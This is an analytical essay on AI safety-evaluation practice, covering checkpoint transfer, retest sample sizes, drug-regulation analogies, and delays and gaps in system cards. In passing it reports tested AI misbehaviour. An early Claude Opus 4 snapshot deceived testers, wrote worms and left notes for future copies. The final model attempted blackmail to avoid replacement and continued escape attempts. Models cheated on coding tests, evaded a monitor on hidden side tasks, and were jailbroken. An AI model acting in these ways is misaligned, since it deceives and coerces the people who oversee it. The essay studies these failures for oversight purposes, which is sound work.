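The last weeks of training can bring more than the minor refinements some developers expect, and Claude Mythos Preview is a recent example. Anthropic gave a first group of organisations access to it on 7 April 2026 under Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Outside testers had run some benchmarks on an earlier internal checkpoint. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared the two versions with the trend since early 2025.

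The early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead of the trend. The April version was about seven months ahead, so roughly four months of ordinary progress separated two checkpoints of the same model. The uncertainty is wide, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months for the April version. The difference also explains why people disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI points out that those who said it was no better were right about the early version.

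The UK AI Security Institute's results changed in the same direction. The institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. In its first test, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so. Five weeks after the launch, the institute posted results for a newer checkpoint, quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). That checkpoint completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

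A training allowance based on small, steady gains between snapshots would have been too low here. A developer that wants to claim a small allowance should show scores from the last few checkpoints, including the one it released, on at least a few quick tests. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government testing institutes, tested a pre-release version of o1, they warned that an updated version might produce different findings.

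An evaluator can also ask a question that allows for further improvement. In its pre-release assessment of GPT-5, METR (2025) asked whether that model "or near-future models" posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. A "no" to that question would still apply after some further training, but not once a model improved by more than the evaluator had assumed. The evaluator should therefore state how much improvement the answer covers.

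### Why behaviour results transfer less well

No similar allowance works for a behaviour test, because one new dataset in post-training can remove or introduce an unwanted behaviour. The usual ways of making a test conservative don't help either. A helpful-only version lacks the refusals the developer wants to measure, and taking the best score from several snapshots makes the model look safer than it is.

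The clearest case is Claude Opus 4, an early snapshot of which Anthropic contracted Apollo Research to test for sabotage and deception. Most of the tests used system prompts telling the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more, and more proactively, than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. When asked about its actions, it sometimes doubled down on the deception. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed, and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but it advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally".

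Anthropic had seen similar behaviour internally. It attributed most, but not all, of it to the snapshot being far too willing to obey harmful system prompts. Early candidates would readily plan terrorist attacks when told to. Anthropic then intervened several times during training and restored a dataset it had accidentally left out. By release, it considered the problem largely solved.

Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version of Opus 4. It relied instead on its own tests of similar scenarios, many of them run with an automated auditing tool, and judged that the model now behaved roughly like other released models in such situations.

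This is real bridging evidence. Anthropic knew the main cause, fixed it, and looked for the behaviour again. But there are several reasons for caution:

- The developer ran the follow-up tests, using different scenarios, so nobody can compare the numbers before and after.
- The fix addressed obedience to harmful prompts, and Anthropic thought that something else had contributed to Apollo's findings.
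- Some related behaviour survived. In one contrived scenario, in which the model learned that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, the final Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, and it did so more readily than earlier models.
- Ordinary training barely penalised the model for continuing an escape attempt that it believed it had already begun. Anthropic added a targeted fix only very late in training, and the behaviour was "still largely present" in the final model.

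Apollo tested and gave advice on an earlier snapshot, so Anthropic did not release a model that Apollo had advised against, but Apollo's work also should not be cited as an outside check on the released Opus 4. The simplest solution would have been to give Apollo the release candidate and a few more days.

Filters and other safeguards raise the same question. In six hours of expert work, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across the board. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its external red teaming confirmed the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks in cybersecurity. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test that configuration, and concludes that nobody knows whether GPT-5.5 is safe to release.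 This seems a little strong, since OpenAI's testers did test the final configuration, but the only evidence about the shipped safeguards came through OpenAI.

### Studies that follow behaviour through training

Researchers have begun to measure behaviour at many checkpoints, usually in models much smaller than commercial ones. Their results support caution about both increases and decreases in a behaviour.

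*SafeBranch* (2026) presents a way to train agents that carry out physical tasks in a simulator. Safety did not improve steadily across training checkpoints. With one training method, it dipped at step 70 before peaking at step 90. Training for too long also reduced ability, and the main method's success rate had fallen to 0.31 by step 150. The evidence is thin, with 32 tasks and one training run per method. *SafeBranch* also uses the same 32 tasks to choose the best checkpoint and to report its score on familiar tasks, which tends to inflate that score. Any developer that picks a release candidate by its safety score should use fresh tests to report how safe it is.

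Some safety training may last, however. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) examines what happens when a developer makes a model safer, then keeps training it to be more useful. The experiments trained models on safety and helpfulness in different orders and scored each one on 72 test tasks, repeating the process with three random splits of the data. Two AI graders alternated, so that no model was scored by the grader whose judgements had trained it. This precaution matters because a model can learn to get high scores from a particular grader without becoming any safer. The "may" in the title is appropriate, and a developer still needs to check whether the safety training has lasted.

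A check that takes less work may be possible. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to detect emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in general. The method reads a model's internal activity and raises an alarm when it starts to resemble that of a misbehaving model. The researchers tested it on 468 checkpoints not used to train it, with 140 prompts covering seven traits. The alarm tracked the drop in the safety score, and the correlations were extremely unlikely to be due to chance (p below 10⁻³⁰). With 468 checkpoints, that implies a correlation of at least about 0.5.

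A correlation of 0.5 is useful for deciding which checkpoints need a full retest, but it is too weak to replace the retest. Still, running 140 prompts per checkpoint is trivial for a large developer, which could easily run a short behaviour suite on every checkpoint and publish the trend up to the released version.

### How large a retest must be

A retest can be too small to rule out a failure rate that matters. If the tested version never misbehaved in 300 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, which is the usual cut-off for a 95% bound. More generally, after zero failures in *n* trials, the upper bound is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. At a 1% failure rate, a million conversations would include about 10,000 failures.

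This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials are 30 runs of each of ten scenarios, runs of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.2 between them (an invented but not extreme figure), the 300 trials carry about as much information as 44 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to nearly 7%. A card should therefore give the number of different scenarios as well as the number of runs.

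Comparing two versions takes many more trials. The table shows how many each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using the conventional 5% significance level:

| Failure rate in the tested version | Failure rate in the shipped version | Trials needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |
| 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |
| 2% | 3% | about 3,800 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | about 11,700 |

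The failure rate doubles in three of the four rows, but the doubling takes more trials to detect when failures are rarer. With 300 trials per version, a comparison would miss a rise from 2% to 4% about seven times out of ten.

The UK AI Security Institute's results for Mythos Preview, for example, come from a small sample. The score rose from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10, but if the two checkpoints were equally capable, a difference at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Stronger evidence that the model improved is that it also finished a simulation no model had finished before, and that Epoch AI found the same pattern in a combined index.

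Running a thousand trials is easy for an automated test with short prompts but hard for a test with human participants or expert graders, which may never be large enough to detect a small change. For those tests, a developer has little choice but to reason from the earlier version's result, and should disclose that it did.

### What drug regulators require after a change

Drug regulators have dealt with this question for decades. A company tests a drug in patients, then changes the tablet's formula or the factory process, and has to show that the old trials still apply. (Studies that a company still owes after approval are a separate matter.)

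For most tablets and capsules, the FDA accepts a bioequivalence study in place of new trials on patients. Volunteers usually take the old and new versions at different times, and researchers measure the highest concentration of the drug in the blood and the total exposure over time. For each measure, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the new version's average to the old one's must fall entirely between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetric as ratios, since 125% is 1 divided by 80%.

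The whole interval has to fall within the limits, which makes it harder for small studies to pass. Suppose two studies both find a ratio of 108%. The larger one has an interval from 96% to 121% and passes, while the smaller one has an interval from 92% to 127% and fails. The company has to prove that the products are similar, so a lack of data counts against it.

AI developers often run a small comparison, find no significant difference and conclude that nothing has changed. But a small enough study will almost never find a significant difference. To follow the drug rule, a developer would instead decide before the retest how much worse the shipped version could be and still count as equivalent. If the tested version fails 2% of the time and the developer would accept a rise of up to two percentage points, it needs about 610 trials per version to have an 80% chance of showing that any rise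 is within that limit, assuming the rate has not changed. For a limit of one point, it needs about 2,400.

Such a limit works for pills because the amount of an ordinary drug that reaches the blood predicts its effect well. No one has an equally reliable measurement for predicting how a language model will behave, so a developer has to measure the behaviour itself.

Large protein drugs are a better comparison, since living cells make them and small changes in the process can alter the product. In 2006 the FDA approved Myozyme, an enzyme for Pompe disease, a rare inherited condition that weakens the muscles. Its manufacturer, Genzyme, was then growing the cells for the American supply in 160-litre vessels. To make more, Genzyme moved to 2,000-litre vessels. The cells and the intended enzyme were the same, but the FDA found differences in the sugars attached to the protein. In 2008 it declined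 to treat the larger-scale version as the same product and required a separate application. In 2010 it approved Lumizyme, which Genzyme made in 4,000-litre vessels, at first only for patients aged eight and over with the later-onset form of the disease.

The FDA may have been too cautious in keeping the two products separate for years. In 2014, after reviewing more data, it judged them chemically and biochemically comparable and extended Lumizyme's approval to patients of all ages.

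"Same base model, small post-training improvements" is the kind of argument that the FDA refused to accept from Genzyme without more evidence. But Genzyme needed a new application and two years, whereas an AI developer can rerun an automated behaviour test on its final checkpoint in a day or two. For tests of that kind, arguing that the versions are similar saves very little time.

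## Judging a safety report published after release

A reader needs a system card to match tests to model versions or to work out an allowance for later training, but some models have been released without one. People used OpenAI's GPT-4o for nearly three months before OpenAI published its card. Until then, they could not check which version the testers had used or what they had found.

### Counting the lag

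Counting the days from a model's release to its card sounds easy, but developers often leave room for argument about both dates.

A safety report's delay runs from the day the model is released, even if the release is a preview or reaches only a few chosen partners. Access only for testing doesn't count as a release. SecureBio, for example, had GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before launch, but only to evaluate it.

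When a developer releases a model in stages, the report lag can differ for each stage. OpenAI released GPT-4o for text and images on 13 May 2024, gave a small group of subscribers its new voice mode on 30 July, and published the model's system card on 8 August. The model's report lag is therefore 87 days, but the 9 days from the voice release is a fairer measure for the parts of the card about voice.

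The lag between a model's release and its safety report ends when the public can read safety results for that model. Telling a journalist that the tests went well does not count. A developer can also publish a model card with little detail and add the important results later, so it is worth recording a second lag for the capability tests that the developer's safety framework requires.

The date on a model card is a good starting point, but it can mislead. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* web page gives a single date for when Google "published or updated" each card. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that date is 27 June 2025, 94 days after the model's release, but the first card came out after 22 days. A list like this makes a developer that updates its cards look slower than one that never does.

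If the date on the list is the release date itself, though, the card must have existed by then. Gemini 3.5 Flash became generally available on 19 May 2026, according to *Google Releases Gemini 3.5 Flash* (van Weelie, 2026). The handyai newsletter, in *Model Drop*, criticised Google for releasing the model without a safety card, but Google's list dates the card to 19 May. The newsletter may have gone out a few hours before the card did. An archived copy of the developer's page is the best way to settle such conflicts.

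Time zones can also shift the count by a day. TIME put the lag for OpenAI's deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports, at 22 days. The lag was 23 days by American dates, but OpenAI launched the tool in Tokyo, where it was already 3 February.

| Model | First use outside the company | First safety report | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 |
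| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 (34 for dangerous-capability results) |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 at the latest | 13 at most |
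| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 0 |

The table shows that Google's practice changed between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It does not show that developers in general were late until 2025 and then improved. The first four models are in the table because people complained about them, and OpenAI published its cards for o1, o3-mini and GPT-5 on release day.

The Grok 4 model card from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is dated 20 August 2025, but nine days later TIME reported that xAI had yet to release any safety report for the model. TIME probably missed the card. If TIME was right, xAI published the card more than 51 days after releasing the model.

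*Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported on 30 September that Google was first giving Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Wider access was to follow after more testing, starting with paying subscribers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's approach to the model's safety on 13 October, and the list of cards has the same date. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is more than 90 pages long, is dated October. The partners therefore had the model for up to 13 days before the public could read about its safety, though an earlier version of the card may have existed. The gap is shorter if measured from the start of wider access.

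The table has no row for Gemini 3.5 Pro because Google never released it. Some released models have no lag to record because the developer never published a report. In April 2025 OpenAI decided not to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". For such models it is best to record the number of days since release and the developer's reason.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model and announced that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The announcement did not mention safety, according to Transformer. A few days later, Google gave the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users and wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

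Google then gave two explanations for the missing card. On 2 April a spokesperson told journalists that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) published this statement a week later. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was experimental. She said Google wanted to release such models in a limited way, collect feedback and improve them, then publish the card at the production launch.

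A release to every free user is not limited in any ordinary sense. The argument still has some merit, because it may not be worth documenting a version in full if a better one will replace it within weeks, and Google did replace this one on 6 May.

The label also made little difference to the model itself. Google called the model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" in the first card, published on 16 April. In a later edition, it said this was the version it now called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)".

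Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) had seven numbered pages and a table of five automated safety tests, with each result given only as a change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the main text test, for example, the rate of policy violations fell by 3.6 percentage points. Without the starting rate, readers cannot tell whether the new model broke Google's policies in 1% of cases or 30%. Google said it had also tested for dangerous abilities before release, under its Frontier Safety Framework, but the card gave no results for those tests.

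Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". He suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests, but said it might have finished them and held back the results until every user had the model. Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). It promised a fuller technical report "once per model family". Bankston worried that versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity would then not get their own reports, although fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

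The dangerous-capability results came out on 28 April, in a 17-page edition of the card. Google found the model below all its thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. However, the model set off an early warning for one of them, Cyber Uplift Level 1, which a model reaches if it could cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. Google sets its early warnings well below the thresholds, so this one meant that a successor might reach the level within months, not that this model was dangerous. Google began testing more often and speeding up its protections.

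This result makes the delay harder to excuse. If Google had it before 25 March, it released the model to the public and did not disclose the warning for 34 days. If the result came later, Google learned of the warning when hundreds of millions of people could already use the model.

The longer technical report followed in June. Google had promised to publish it after the model became generally available, which happened on 17 June. By 26 June, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) referred readers to it. Google therefore kept to its schedule, but the report came out about three months after people began using the model.

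In August, Google told TIME that it had given the model to several outside organisations, including Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. The institute got it only after the release on 25 March, so its findings could not have influenced the decision to release. In April, Google had declined to answer direct questions about the institute's role.

On 29 August, 60 British members of parliament and peers accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust" in an open letter. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, organised the letter, but the letter's main facts match what Google told journalists. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that the signatories wanted Google to count a model as deployed from the day the public gets access. They also asked for a fixed timetable for safety reports, and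 for the names of all outside testers and the exact dates of their tests. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

### The April and May editions of the card

The next dated edition of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), from 9 May, covers the March version and the one that replaced it on 6 May. Comparing it with the April edition shows how much a card can change in 23 days:

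| | 16 April | 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of dangerous-capability reports | "at regular cadences, including one coming soon" | Gone |
| When Google ran its safety tests | "prior to release" | Not stated |
| Dangerous-capability results | None | About nine pages |
| Outside testers | Not mentioned | Mentioned, not named |
| March version, change in text violations | −3.6 points | −7.0 points |
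| March version, change in image violations | −4.2 points | −0.8 points |
| March version, change in following instructions safely | +12.6 points | +4.3 points |

Google had kept its promise of a report "coming soon", though as a section of the card rather than a separate document. It later published separate reports, such as the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). But anyone who first opened the card after 9 May could not tell that Google had promised a report, or a regular series of them. Readers who want to check whether a developer has kept such a promise therefore need to save the first version of the card.

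The April wording in the second row of the table was the clearest public statement that Google had run its Frontier Safety Framework tests before releasing the model. It does not appear in the edition that contained the results, though this may be only a change of style. Google also wrote in May that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any threshold. A developer would need that argument only if it had not yet tested the new model, or wanted to explain why it had felt safe going ahead.

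The last three rows compare the same model with the same older model, yet the results differ by several points. Google said it had improved its tests and told readers not to compare the results with those in earlier cards. The 12.6-point gain in following instructions shrank to 4.3 under the newer test.

Google repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests on the 6 May version and wrote "N/A" for weapons, AI research and deception. It reasoned that the March version had not set off any early warning in those areas, so a slightly newer version was unlikely to reach a threshold. In cybersecurity, where there had been a warning, the new version solved 22 of 48 challenges, compared with 21 before. Retesting only the areas with a warning is sensible as long as the warnings are set low enough that the training between versions is unlikely to take a model from below the warning level to the threshold.

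### Missing tests, unpublished tests and corrected reports

A late card can mean that the developer released the model before finishing its tests, or that it finished the tests but was slow to publish the results. A card can also look late because the developer corrected it. These cases call for different responses. If the tests are unfinished, nobody knows how risky the model is, and if the results are unpublished, only the developer knows. A correction usually leaves the public better informed.

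Until a developer publishes a model card, outsiders can't tell whether it skipped tests or ran them without publishing the results, as Transformer pointed out three days after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developer's statements can help a little. A company that has finished its tests can easily list them, with the version tested and the date each test ended. Google's statement of 2 April mentioned "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", which the model card two weeks later listed separately from the Frontier Safety Framework tests. The statement's list began with "including", so leaving out the Framework tests doesn't prove that Google hadn't run them, but it would have been reasonable to ask about dangerous-capability tests.

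Dates from outside testers are better evidence than the developer's own because outside testers have less reason to distort them. The UK AI Security Institute's test of Gemini 2.5 Pro was certainly unfinished on release day, whatever Google had finished internally. Some of the red teaming for GPT-4o was also unfinished at release and went on until late June, about six weeks later.

Deep research was a mixture of the two. OpenAI wrote in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) that it had carried out "rigorous safety testing" before launching the tool to subscribers on its most expensive plan, and that it took time for further human and automated testing of some risks before releasing the tool more widely. So at launch, most of the tests were probably finished but unpublished, and others were still to come. OpenAI gave Transformer some information about its testing when asked, which Google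 had not done by the time the newsletter came out.

The change log that OpenAI put at the top of its GPT-6 Astra card in September 2026 has several kinds of entry:

- **Correction.** On 22 September OpenAI revised the scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.
- **Clarification.** On 9 September it specified which of its alignment tests it had built after training and how one of them, a "honeypot" test, related to training. It added that the absence of failures in these tests "does not establish reliability across settings".
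- **Removal.** On the same day it rewrote the section on a model's reasoning about how graders will judge it, and took out a chart comparing models "to reduce confusion".
- **Addition.** On 22 September it added results for two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and for Astra on updated alignment tests. On 29 September it added an appendix about dots, a line of agents that run on Astra.

Only the HealthBench entry describes an error in the results, and users had the wrong scores for 19 days. The log does not list the old scores, so a reader needs the first copy of the card to see how large the error was or whether it had made the model look better. The clarification about alignment matters more for judging safety, because someone who read the card in its first six days could have taken a clean result on those tests as stronger evidence than OpenAI thought it was.

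None of these changes should count as report lag. If readers treated a correction like a late report, developers would have a reason to leave errors in place. A developer deserves credit for publishing a change log, and more if it includes the old numbers. Google also corrected results in its May 2025 card, including the scores for AI research tasks, but put the note in the middle of the relevant section, where few readers would look.

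### What developers promised, and what the law requires

Google's critics accused it of breaking voluntary pledges. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other leading AI companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope" and to include the safety evaluations. The scope was models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to assess a model's risks "before deploying" it and to "publicly report" its capabilities and limitations.

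Neither pledge gave a deadline for the report. Most people would expect a report about a release to come with it, and leading companies had usually published theirs that way. Google therefore broke with custom and arguably with the spirit of the pledges, though a strict reader could still say that a card published 22 days after release met their wording.

The critics have a stronger case on outside testing. The Seoul companies also promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" took part in assessing risks. According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google explicitly violated this commitment. Google had named several testers by the time of the lawmakers' letter, but only after five months and repeated questions from journalists. Giving the UK institute access only after release is less clearly a violation, because the companies had promised only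 to consider outside results "as appropriate".

Later rules are much more exact about timing:

| Rule | When the report is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | No date | The public |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | No date for the report; the risk assessment comes before deployment | The public, with exceptions for risk and trade secrets |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later on conditions | The EU's AI Office; a summary for the public where needed |
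| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Before or at deployment | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Before or at deployment | The public |

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report "before, or concurrently with, deploying a new frontier model" or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A system card can serve as the report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and a watchdog group has already alleged a breach.

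The law would have left little room for the "experimental" argument. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A free chatbot counts as deployment even if it is labelled experimental. Access for cybersecurity partners also counts if they mainly use the model to defend their own systems, but not if they mainly test it for the developer. Many early-access programmes involve both. The law also doesn't define "substantially modified", so a developer that improves a model through post-training, as OpenAI did with o1 twelve days after launch, has to decide for itself whether to publish a new report.

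Companies that sign the EU Code agree to send the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. They can send it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they promptly send an interim report. This interim report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and describe any important changes in the risks since the company's last assessment.

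Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April 2025, one day after a period of 15 business days from the model's release would have ended. But the Code allows this time for reports to the regulator, which receives the interim version in the meantime. The public may wait longer, since signatories have to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. A company can therefore comply with the Code while its users have no published report to read. If it sells the same model in California, SB 53 closes most of that gap.

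Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. The bill the legislature passed required developers to publish a general safety protocol and keep records of their tests. Amendments agreed at the signing brought the text close to California's law, including its timing for reports. Developers in New York have 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of California's usual 15 days.

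### How much a short lag is worth

A report is most useful while people are still deciding whether and how to use a model. Businesses build products on a new model in its first weeks, and attackers start looking for weaknesses on the first day. New versions also come out quickly now. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so if GPT-6 Astra's system card had been delayed as long as GPT-4o's, the model would already have had a successor when the card came out.

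A card due on release day also gives the safety team some power inside the company. If the team has not finished its work, the missing sections are visible before the launch, when managers can still postpone it. After release, the team is under less pressure to finish, and an alarming result is much more awkward to publish.

Publishing a safety report at release takes a developer little extra work if the tests are done. A developer that needs more time could publish a few pages on release day with the results it has, the version it tested and a list of unfinished tests. Google could have done this for Gemini 2.5 Pro without giving up its experimental releases.

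The number of people with access also matters. A delay of up to 13 days while only a small group of security professionals has access, as with Gemini 4 Argon, exposes far fewer people than a delay of 22 days while hundreds of millions do. Releasing a powerful model to defenders first, so that they can fix their systems, may be safer than withholding it from everyone until the report is ready. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra to defenders first, as Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported, and still published the card on the first day.

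A developer may also reasonably withhold details of a working jailbreak or an unpatched software flaw until it has fixed the problem, because those details would help attackers. This affects only a few paragraphs, and the rest of the report can come out on time.

To meet a strict deadline, developers may leave out slow tests with human participants, run them on an older checkpoint, or publish a card with little in it. OpenAI published the card for o1 on release day but needed two more weeks to explain which versions it had tested. If Google had published its thin April card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, the lag would have been zero, but the public would still have had to wait until 28 April to learn about the cybersecurity warning. A card published soon after release is worth reading, but its timing is not a reason to trust it.

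Report lag also leaves out the time a model spends in use inside the company. OpenAI's staff were using GPT-6 Astra before its release, under restrictions that the company tightened when it realised the model might reach its highest level of cyber capability. If a model helps write code and run experiments at its developer, some of the most serious risks may come in the weeks before release. SB 53 covers this period separately by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, usually every three months. These summaries are not public.

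## Spotting an assessment that has been put off

A developer can publish a system card on release day that names every checkpoint correctly and still leave the main safety assessment for later. Its own rules often allow this. The developer usually gives a reason, which is worth finding because it nearly always depends on an assumption that readers can check.

### Models that are only a little better

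Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, less than three months after Opus 4, and did not repeat the full assessment it had carried out for the older model. The Responsible Scaling Policy then in force required a comprehensive assessment only for a model "notably more capable" than the last one to have had one. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Opus 4.1 gives the definition. A model is notably more capable in either of two cases:

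- It does notably better on automated tests in risky areas, by a margin worth at least four times the "effective compute".
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other work on bringing out its abilities has accumulated.

Effective compute treats better training methods as extra computing power. In an example from the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), tripling both computing power and training efficiency multiplies effective compute by nine. A developer could therefore pass the fourfold mark without buying new chips.

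Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 met neither condition, though it gave no estimate of the model's effective compute. The policy required no further testing, but Anthropic ran a set of automated tests anyway:

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful requests handled safely | 97.27% | 98.76% |
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Hacking challenges solved at least once in 30 attempts, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
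| Creative biology questions | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Second long virology task | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Best speed-up of a piece of computing code | 72.65× | 58.47× |
| Cheating on coding problems that invite it | 9% | 12% |

These scores look like those of a slightly improved model, with some higher and others lower. Anthropic also had an automated auditor hold 1,160 simulated conversations with each model, and Opus 4.1 went along with extreme misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4.

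Anthropic skipped trials with human participants, expert red teaming, and one of its two suites of AI research tasks. It also did not ask its government partners to test the model, because it thought their work on Opus 4 "remain[ed] relevant". Automated tests are good at detecting general improvement, but they can miss a new ability that nobody has written a test for, which experts are more likely to notice. Anthropic had reported in the card for Opus 4 that several outside red teamers found that model "qualitatively" different from anything they had tested before.

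The addendum also corrects the Claude 4 card. Anthropic had gotten two of the five scores wrong on a test of evading DNA synthesis screening. It had also reported that Opus 4 cheated on impossible coding tasks 5% of the time when told not to, instead of 19%. So a reader who relies on an older model's full assessment should look for corrections in its successors' documents.

Small steps can add up to a large one. Suppose each new model has 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before it, a made-up but plausible figure. No model would be "notably more capable" than its predecessor, but after three releases the total gain would be 1.6³, or 4.1 times, which passes the fourfold mark. Anthropic's old rule handled this properly by comparing each model with the last one that had been comprehensively assessed. On the software problems in the table, Anthropic's threshold was half of the 42 problems,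 or 21. Opus 4.1 scored 1.8 higher than Opus 4, and two more gains of that size would bring the score to 22, above the threshold.

The current policy compares models differently. Between its regular reports, Anthropic promises a separate risk analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The clause sets no numerical threshold, and an analysis in an ordinary system card counts as public. Read literally, a series of modest upgrades, each with a brief risk analysis in its card, might never trigger the separate analysis. The regular reports limit the problem, since one is due at least every six months.

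Anthropic still leaves out the tests with people for some models. In its online model summaries, Anthropic (2026) reports that it used only automated tests to assess chemical and biological risks from Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, because the model "is not at the frontier". As it had with Opus 5, it also relied on its assessment of a stronger model. It had found that Claude Opus 5.5 was below its higher thresholds, and concluded that Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 must be too. Sonnet 5.5 scored only slightly lower than Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's combined capability index (167.93 against 169.12). Haiku 5.5 scored far lower, but it beat the larger Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences.

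Anthropic did not apply the argument to misbehaviour, because a less capable model can still act against its developer's wishes. It tested whether Haiku 5.5 could carry out a harmful side task without an automated monitor catching it. On one test, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time when the monitor could not read the model's reasoning, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5.

### A stronger variant with no card of its own

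On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and a more powerful variant, GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers only the first. The omission is easy to miss because anyone who searches for the GPT-5.4 card will find the one for Thinking.

Parv Mahajan and a co-author drew attention to it in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026). ("SOTA" is short for "state of the art".) They compared Pro with the best models from Google and Anthropic on five benchmarks, and Pro came first on four:

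| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 94.3% | 94.4% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 44.4% | 42.7% | 40.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 51.4% | 58.7% | 53.1% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 77.1% | 83.3% | 68.8% |
| Finding facts on the web (BrowseComp) | 85.9% | 89.3% | 84.0% |

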